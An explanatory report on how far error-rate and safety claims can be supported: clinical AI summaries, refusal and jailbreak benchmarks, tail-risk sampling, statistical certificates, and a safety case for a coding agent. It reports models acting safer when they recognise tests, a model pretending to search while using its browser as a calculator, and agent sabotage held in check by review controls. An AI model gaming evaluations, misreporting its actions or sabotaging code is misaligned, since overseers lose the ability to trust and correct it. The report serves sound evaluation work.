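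Those false alarms are still far fewer than 300,000 full reviews, so a combined design might work. Suppose a company runs a detector over 320,000 summaries and clinicians read the 3,200 it flags. To measure how often the detector misses severe errors, the clinicians insert 200 of them into clean summaries, and the detector catches 194. The company can then be 95 percent confident that the detector catches at least 94 percent of such errors. If the clinicians find no severe error among the flagged summaries, the result supports a rate below one in 100,000. The reading would take about two and a half working years, which a company with several clinicians could manage.

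Each of this design's two bounds has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in the final claim is only 90 percent. A more serious weakness is that the errors clinicians insert may be easier to spot than the model's own, in which case the detector would catch a smaller share of the model's errors than of the inserted ones.

### Several summaries of the same patient

The formula also assumes that the summaries are independent, but a million summaries for 72,000 patients average about 14 per patient. If the software misreads a drug allergy on Monday, it may well repeat the error on Tuesday, because the record is much the same. Fourteen clean summaries of one patient are therefore weaker evidence than 14 of different patients.

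Statisticians often correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the "design effect":

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

$m$ is the number of summaries per patient, and $\rho$ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster within a patient, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (complete repetition). With 14 summaries per patient and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.3 and the company needs about 689,000 clean summaries. A $\rho$ of 0.5 raises this to about 2.2 million. With a $\rho$ of 1, extra summaries from the same patient add no information, so the company needs 299,600 patients, or about 4.2 million summaries. These figures are approximate because some patients stay much longer than others. An error this rare would also appear too few times in the data for anyone to estimate $\rho$ well.

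If a perfect reviewer had found no severe errors in the million summaries of 2023, and the summaries had been independent, the upper bound on the severe error rate would have been about one in 334,000. If each patient's summaries had completely repeated one another, the bound would have been about one in 24,000, too high to support the advertised rate.

A company can avoid the problem by checking one randomly chosen summary per patient. If the ratio of 14 summaries per patient still held, 5.4 million summaries would cover about 390,000 patients, so by 2024 Pieces may have had enough records for this test. But this method gives a patient who stayed two days as much weight as one who stayed two months. If errors are more common in long, complicated stays, the test will underestimate the rate per summary.

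A single fault can also cause errors for many patients. An update that makes the software misread one laboratory's units could affect a whole hospital on the same day. Pieces said in 2023 that its error rate was "improving rapidly" and that it customised the output for each customer. Both statements suggest that the million summaries came from several versions of the product. If so, old summaries would overestimate the error rate of a version that had improved, but provide little evidence about one that had got worse or about a hospital with a different set-up.

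### What the number counts

"One per 100,000" needs a unit. Pieces' chief executive spoke of errors per million "summaries generated", which suggests the company counted summaries. Researchers often count sentences or single facts instead, and the choice of unit greatly affects the error rate.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 consultation notes written by GPT-4. The clinicians found 191 hallucinated sentences and judged 84 of them to be major errors. The hallucination rate was therefore 1.5 percent of sentences, but 42 hallucinated sentences per 100 notes. Major errors occurred in 0.65 percent of sentences, or about 19 times per 100 notes.

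The notes in that study averaged 29 sentences. A 2026 study of a summary tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, found about 60 separate facts per summary. If Pieces' summaries were of similar length, "one severe error per 100,000" could have meant any of the following:

| Unit | Severe errors in 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|
| Patient (14 summaries each) | about 4 |
| Summary | 54 |
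| Sentence (29 per summary) | about 1,570 |
| Fact (60 per summary) | about 3,240 |

The word "severe" is just as open to interpretation. Counting serious errors separately makes sense. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a note that wrongly says the patient's wife is vomiting, an error that will probably not affect the patient's care. Reiter argues that a system with more errors overall can be better if fewer of them do damage. But companies and researchers define serious errors differently. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and 44 percent of the hallucinations in their study qualified. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, applied the same test and rated 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

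Abridge uses a different test. It calls an unsupported statement major if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm the patient's care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. It also considers an error potentially less severe if readers would easily recognise it. Under that approach, a tenfold overdose that any nurse would notice could rank below a slightly wrong dose that would go undetected. A company could defend either ranking, but a hospital that sees only the word "severe" cannot tell which one the company used.

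Pieces used its own classification of errors, so its rate may have been accurate by that standard. That defends the claim only if the hospitals understood the standard. The rate also depends on when the company counted errors. Pieces described "human-in-the-loop supervision" as part of its system, but did not specify in its 2023 announcement whether the rate includes errors that a supervisor corrected before the summary reached the ward. A rate measured after correction describes the service as a whole, and would hold only while the supervisors kept up with the volume.

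A hallucination rate normally excludes omissions, which can also harm patients, for example when a summary fails to mention a blood thinner. Asgari and colleagues measured an omission rate of 3.45 percent, more than twice the hallucination rate they measured.

### What studies have measured

No published error rate for AI clinical notes is nearly as low as one severe error in 100,000. Asgari and colleagues found a rate of major errors per note almost 19,000 times higher. This comparison is unfair to Pieces in some respects, because the study used an older model, tried different set-ups and defined "major" broadly. The researchers all had ties to TORTUS, which sells AI note-taking software, but this gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate the errors. Still, better software and a narrower definition would have to explain a very large difference.

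The Epic study is newer and found a higher rate. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results from a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79 percent of them as hallucinations. Yesil Science overstates this result when it concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one fact in eight. The researchers validated the detector on only five summaries containing 295 facts, where it disagreed with physicians on about 3 percent. Disagreements at that rate could move the 11.79 percent by several points in either direction, and they are about 3,000 times more common than the errors Pieces claimed to measure. The 11.79 percent also includes hallucinations of every severity.

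The Epic study also found that the tool drew on an average of only 5.8 percent of the available patient notes, so omissions may be a larger problem than inventions. When the researchers had it regenerate summaries, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs. An error-free summary is therefore weak evidence that the next one the tool writes for the same patient would also be error-free.

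A pilot at Stanford looks much more favourable. It let doctors use or ignore AI-drafted summaries of a patient's stay and asked them to report any inaccuracies (Stanford University, 2026). *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports that doctors used the AI's text in 57 percent of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and rated 88 of them as posing no potential for harm. They judged that one could have caused moderate harm and that none could have caused severe harm or death. By the rule of three, zero severe cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The result supports using the tool with a doctor's review, but it does not support a claim about rare errors.

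Doctors make mistakes in these documents too, and Pieces' announcement cited studies in which as many as 10 percent of patient records contained serious factual errors. Comparing a product with doctors takes much less evidence than establishing an error rate of one in 100,000. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a test in which 12 doctors rated discharge summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They approved 92 percent of the AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 percent of those written by clinicians. If the ratings are independent, about 50 summaries of each kind give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, but a sample of that size would almost certainly miss the kind of severe error covered by Pieces' claim.

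## Safety benchmark scores: what a clean test result shows about rare harms

Pieces Technologies' error rate described summaries that hospitals were already using. Companies that train language models usually publish benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests with a rule for grading the replies. A refusal benchmark consists of harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and its score is the share that the model declines.

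OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's refusals. The result supports the claim that Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many of these requests as Sol did. It does not show how often Astra helps a hacker in practice, because the test requests are presumably harder than most real ones and OpenAI also runs separate filters that may stop a reply the model should not have written.

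### What a clean sheet shows

The most reassuring test result is no harmful replies at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions that must hold before a test result supports a conclusion about real use. The test must include enough requests to detect harm at the rate in question. Those requests must represent the ones the model will receive after release. The model's good behaviour must also extend to requests outside the test, since a model can learn to refuse particular wordings of a harmful request and still answer others.

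Arithmetic can settle whether a test is large enough. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 requests. If a model gives a harmful reply to one request in 1,000, the chance that all 520 replies are harmless is 0.999<sup>520</sup>, or 59.4 percent. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. It depends heavily on how rare the harm is:

| True harm rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
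|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 requests, so these suites can support claims about common failures but not rare ones. By the rule of three, a clean AdvBench result puts the upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about one in 174. A provider could publish that bound at no extra cost.

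Kaur also calculates how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either $p$ or half of $p$. A clean result on $n$ requests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000 and 520 requests, $\Lambda$ is 0.77. After a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent instead of 50. To halve the odds, a test needs about $1.39/p$ requests. Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent requests, so no feasible benchmark of this kind could even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For those harms, Kaur argues that developers should look for other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

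The boundary depends on that assumed ceiling. A million requests would move the boundary to 1.4 in a million, and automated testing on that scale already exists, but the extra requests have to be independent. Benchmarks often contain many versions of one template, so Kaur applies the correction statisticians use for several summaries of one patient. With 25 versions per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests would provide as much information as about 153 independent ones.

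A single harmful reply can provide more information than a test with none. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, one harmful reply among 520 provides about 26 times as much evidence about which rate is right, measured in bits, as no harmful replies among 520. At a rate of one in 100, finding none is the stronger evidence, because harm that common should have appeared.

Many published results leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine provider documents from 2023 to 2025 and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of tests. That result, in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, was four failures in 328 requests. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each request and did not publish how many replies were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per reply.

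### Test requests and real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is unsurprising, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The benchmarks may still resemble what malicious users send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

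OpenAI has checked whether its own test scores predict what happens after release. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include scores on production requests that had previously caused failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used those scores to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

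Their alternative was right in 92 percent of the same cases. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data.
2. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model label the failures, and use their frequency as the forecast.
5. Repeat the measurement on real conversations after release and compare.

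OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts missed the real rate by a median factor of 1.5. Some missed by much more. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each failure would stay as common as with the previous model. It was better mainly for failures that became much more or less common.

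OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on difficult requests from production and from people hired to provoke failures. That evidence fits the claim as worded, but it would be much weaker support for a claim that ordinary users will see fewer harmful replies.

Simulation cannot measure very rare failures either. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

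Outside evaluators usually cannot run the strongest version of this test because the real conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it missed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A wrapper company may be better placed because, if its customers have agreed, it can replay its own conversations through its own instructions and filters each time the model provider releases an update.

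### One answer compared with 10,000

Benchmarks usually try each request once or a few times, so they can miss rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured what they miss, using five small open models and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks. Each model first gave one "greedy" answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. A separate judge model scored every answer for harm.

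| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were harmless, so it is not a failure rate. But, like Larsen's results from 20 tries per request, it shows that a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it the next time. Repeated sampling also revealed a difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had tied on greedy answers.

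The judge's mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have an answer flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests that the judge was much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The models are also small and do not reason before answering, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products.

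Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the refusals. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore miss common failures as well as rare ones.

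### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and even that many give a poor estimate of a probability near one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the compute needed. They built an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, sampled from it, and corrected the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

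A small invented example shows the correction. Suppose a model can answer a request in only three ways:

| Answer | Probability in the real model | Probability in the unsafe version | Weight (real ÷ unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The true probability of harm is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A tester who does not know this could estimate it in four steps:

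1. Draw ten answers from the unsafe version. Suppose they are five refusals, three of answer A and two of answer B.
2. Give each refusal a value of zero.
3. Give each harmful answer its weight, which is its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the unsafe version.
4. Add the values and divide by ten: (3 × 0.000267 + 2 × 0.0001) ÷ 10 = 0.0001.

This draw gives exactly the right answer. With four of answer A and one of answer B, the estimate would be 0.000117, which is still close. Ten answers from the real model would almost certainly all be refusals, giving an estimate of zero. In general, for $k$ answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, the estimate is

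$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability in the real model, $q$ is the probability in the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

The method can fail if the unsafe version rarely gives an answer that accounts for much of the real model's probability of harm. Suppose there is also a harmful answer C, with a probability of 0.0005 in the real model and 0.001 in the unsafe version. The true probability of harm is now 0.0006. Ten draws will miss C 99 percent of the time, and the estimate will then be too low, at about 0.0001. In the other 1 percent of cases, C gets a weight of 0.5 and pushes the estimate above 0.05, which is high enough to make the estimates right on average.

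Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by blending the unsafe version with the original model. On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The method requires the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A wrapper company that rents access to a commercial model does not have them.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, using a method that needs only the models' replies. Their program works in stages. For example, it might find the tenth of requests with the longest replies, generate more requests like those, and again keep the tenth with the longest replies. If a fifth of the replies exceed the length limit after three such stages, the estimate is 0.1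 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The program needed as few as 200 replies. But it built its requests from another model's tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of rates in real use. Applying the method to harm would also require a judge that can tell when one reply is slightly more harmful than another.

### From 1,000 requests to millions

Importance sampling covers only the requests in the test. Real users will send many more, and some of those will be more likely to produce a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more likely in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

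They begin by estimating the probability $p$ that each test request produces the harmful behaviour. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. For many kinds of data, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests expected to include one such high score. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger values of $n$.

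Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst of all has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in requests. On a straight line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Forecast chance of harm from the worst one |
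|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A test with one reply per request would almost certainly have found no harm. Yet the forecast is that a million requests will include one that produces harm in about one of every 15 attempts. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If the worst test request had a measured probability of one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the last row would change to about one in 80.

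Jones and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in up to 500,000 requests. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but their experiments don't show this because they never went beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test.

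Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether at least one request would produce such a reply more than half the time.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same mix. A company could approximate that mix by sampling requests from a trial launch, but a new feature or a new group of customers would change it. The method also assumes that nobody adapts their requests to the model. A company could use the resulting forecast to decide whether to release a product, but it would need stronger evidence to advertise a rate.

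### Proven bounds and certificates

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for computing a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given request. The method treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at each token, and a program explores the branches most likely to lead to harm. Whenever it reaches a harmful partial reply, it adds the probability of that branch to a total. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the true probability of harm is at least that high.

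In one experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, a result compatible with any rate up to 4.9 percent. With the same computing budget, the search proved that the rate was at least six in 10 million. That disproves any claim that the model never gives a harmful reply to this request, but the true rate could be anywhere between those two figures, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The proof also depends on the program that decides what is harmful, which in this experiment was a list of three terms.

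A safety claim needs an upper bound on the harm rate. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates one for a model with guardrails (checks on its output), and the bound holds with a probability chosen in advance. The method can also correct for testing several configurations. Without such a correction, if a company tested 20 configurations, all exactly at the permitted harm rate, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would pass a test at 95 percent confidence, assuming the results were independent.

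Any such bound applies to a particular mix of requests. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining that mix exactly, so that others can draw a fresh sample and check the result. The paper reports, with 95 percent confidence, that a small Qwen model had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information when given one set of adversarial requests. A certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for the judge's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with human labels, but any bias in those labels carries over into the certificate.

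None of these methods determines how low a failure rate should be. The "reasonable basis" standard in US advertising law does not set a number. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds the same gap in the EU's AI Act and proposes that a public authority first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. The company would then have to show, with a statistical test that others can repeat, that its system stays below that rate. This would stop a company from choosing its threshold after seeing its results.

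The test Levy and Perl propose is less convincing for language models. It makes small random changes to an input, records how close the system comes to a wrong answer, and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to those scores to estimate the chance of failure. When the changes are typing errors in text given to a language model, the scores often do not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl point to a check in which the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rates. But the failure rates in that check were around 6 percent, so it provides little support for estimates of rare failures.

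Their example is a car's braking system with a permitted failure rate of one in a billion per hour. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the error in an average. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

### Claims of resistance to attackers

Levy and Perl exclude attackers from their certificate, and most of the other methods need a fixed mix of requests. Attackers choose their requests, learn from failed attempts and share what works, so their success rate can change overnight even if the model doesn't. A company therefore has no fixed rate to estimate and can only report how much attack effort has failed so far.

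Such a claim might read, "In March, ten specialists each spent 40 hours trying to make version 3 produce instructions for fraud, and none succeeded." A company could substantiate that with its records, but they would not support the absolute claim that version 3 "cannot be jailbroken". The company would also have to repeat the work before using the original sentence for version 4.

Kaur explains how to weigh a failed attack. An expert who sends 100 messages and adjusts each one in light of the last has made one attack, not 100. Another independent attack means starting again with a different person (or a different random seed, if software runs the attack) and nothing carried over. How strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is safe depends on how much more often such attacks succeed against unsafe models than against safe ones. If the attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models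 and 10 percent of safe ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it succeeds against 85 percent of safe ones instead, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

A company can estimate the first of those percentages only by trying the same campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often have such models but almost never publish the result. Without that result, the experts' failure to break a model may mean only that they were not very good at breaking models.

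OpenAI's score of 91.5 percent comes from a set of tests, so it is a different kind of evidence. It is useful for comparing Astra with Sol, but it does not estimate how often a new attacker would succeed.

### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. For every type of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

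A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Conventional alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In these tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length.

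Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. In the change log, it notes that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advises reading the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often and scored higher on safety. It also cites an experiment in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding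 or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. A provider that reports "low evaluation awareness" therefore needs to say which measure it used.

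If models do behave more safely when they detect a test, a clean result may not rule out a harm rate that it otherwise would. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1 percent of requests when it does not detect a test, and to none when it does. If it detects 99 percent of the test requests, its harm rate in the test is one in 10,000, and it has a 95 percent chance of a clean result on 520 requests. If it detected none of them, the chance would be 0.5 percent.

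Adding more test requests of the same kind is inefficient, because the model would recognise nearly all of them as tests too. More realistic requests help more. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5.1 percent of them as tests, close to its rate for real use. A company launching a new kind of product has no such conversations to replay until customers start using it.

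## A safety case for a coding agent: how an assurance argument supports a claim

A test result covers a model's replies to one set of requests. Whether a product is safe enough to use also depends on the people and equipment around it, what happens when it fails, and how much failure is acceptable. Engineers in several dangerous industries combine evidence on these points in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

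### Where safety cases come from and what goes into one

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They suited regulation in which the authority sets a goal and each company has to show how its design meets it. Railway systems need a safety case under EN 50129 (Hobbs, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015), and cars need one under ISO 26262. British military aircraft have them, and AI note-taking tools in the National Health Service need them. AI developers took up the idea around 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies on severe risks.

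A safety case starts with a top claim and a description of the system and its setting. Engineers split the top claim into sub-claims, and split those again, until each one is small enough for a test result or a record to support it. At every split, they must also give a reason why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. This reason, called a warrant or side-claim, is easy to leave out. For example, working brakes, doors and signals make a train safe only if nothing else on it can hurt people. A defeater is a reason that would undo a step if it were true, such as a fire risk that nobody listed.

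Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims appear as "goals", and Claims–Arguments–Evidence, which has a separate element for the reasoning between a claim and its support.

### The RobotCorp case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent, a language model that writes and submits software changes, to write code for the robots. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, an old model that the researchers chose because its developer, Google DeepMind, had published a safety case for it.

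The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The claim depends on the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but may not merge it into the product until the team repeats its checks.

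Nobody could test the top claim directly. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 three-month deployments without harm, or 7,500 years of operation. Splitting the claim produces parts that a company can test. One path from top to bottom runs as follows:

1. The chance of unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000. Half of this allowance goes to harm from human malice and half to everything else.
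2. Harm without human malice therefore gets 1 in 20,000, which the team divides equally between the agent's mistakes and deliberate sabotage by the agent.
3. The chance that sabotaged product code causes unacceptable harm is below 1 in 40,000.
4. RobotCorp's checks stop at least a set share of harmful code before it enters the product.
5. Several automated tools with different detection methods examine the code on a system that the agent cannot alter.
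6. The evidence is a measurement of whether the tools miss the same faults.

The team leaves human malice and honest mistakes to separate safety cases, which it did not write. So the branch about faulty code formally covers only sabotage, though most of its checks would also catch ordinary bugs.

Three arguments support step 3. The first, adapted from Google DeepMind's case, is that the model lacks the abilities it would need for covert sabotage. The team expects to delete this argument. The second relies on the robots, which have a separate safety monitor and physical limits that the agent's code cannot override. The third relies on oversight of the code, which begins at step 4.

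The team has not yet shown that the legs reduce the risk to 1 in 40,000, but invented figures can illustrate how they might. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of producing dangerous code in three months, the checks miss 1 in 20 instances of such code, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 20 of the instances the checks miss. Multiplying these gives 1 in 40,000. But if the physical limits can never contain the code that the checks miss, they don't reduce the risk any further, and the chance is 1 in 2,000.

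The draft's risk budget also leaves nothing for harm that the agent causes directly on RobotCorp's own systems, because product code uses up the whole 1 in 40,000 for sabotage. The team acknowledges that it has not set these allocations yet.

The automated tools in step 5 are one of five controls on the code:

- A gate blocks any change that does not match an approved requirement.
- The automated tools look for faults.
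- A further analysis covers the agent's whole history of changes, because several harmless-looking changes can add up to a dangerous one.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- If RobotCorp confirms sabotage, it suspends the agent and withdraws its recent work.

The team recorded a defeater against each control. The gate cannot detect a wrong requirement. The tools may miss the same problems, in which case several of them catch no more than one would. The analysis of combined changes has no precedent, so nobody knows how well it should perform. If RobotCorp discovers a problem only after a merge, the bad code stays in the product until the company removes it.

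All the evidence for this leg is labelled "to be gathered". Some of it would be fairly easy to gather. If RobotCorp planted 299 harmful changes and the checks caught every one, that would show with 95 percent confidence that the checks catch at least 99 percent of harmful changes. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, as with errors that clinicians insert into medical summaries.

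The case therefore does not conclude that the agent is safe to deploy. The team began with that question but could not make the argument, so it asked instead whether RobotCorp should keep paying for the controls and the evidence. It answered that a case for deployment looks possible if RobotCorp builds the controls and the evidence meets its targets. The team lists 18 defeaters and marks one as superseded. The other 17 remain unresolved to some degree, including the objection that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000.

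RobotCorp would have saved a lot of work if it could have reused Google DeepMind's safety case, as a carmaker uses a supplier's safety documents. But Google DeepMind's argument depended on Google's oversight of the model, and a customer buys the model without that oversight. The argument also covered only "severe" harm, which reviewers took to start at about $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Suppliers of car and railway components state the conditions of use under which their safety claims hold. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same, because otherwise every company that builds a product on their models has to make its own safety argument about a component it knows little about.

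### Kinds of argument and evidence

RobotCorp's is mainly a control argument: the agent may be capable of harm, but something will stop it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish this from inability and trustworthiness arguments. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add several more. Applied to a coding agent, the main kinds look like this:

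| Kind of argument | Example | A likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not skilled enough to break into the company's network | A new version may be |
| Control | Reviewers and physical limits stop dangerous code | Both may fail for the same reason |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could do harm but reliably won't | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real work |
| Comparative | The agent's code is no more dangerous than the staff's | Nobody has shown that the staff's code is safe enough |
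| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a set limit | The estimate may depend on guesses |
| Conformity | The team followed a recognised standard | The standard may not fit the product |

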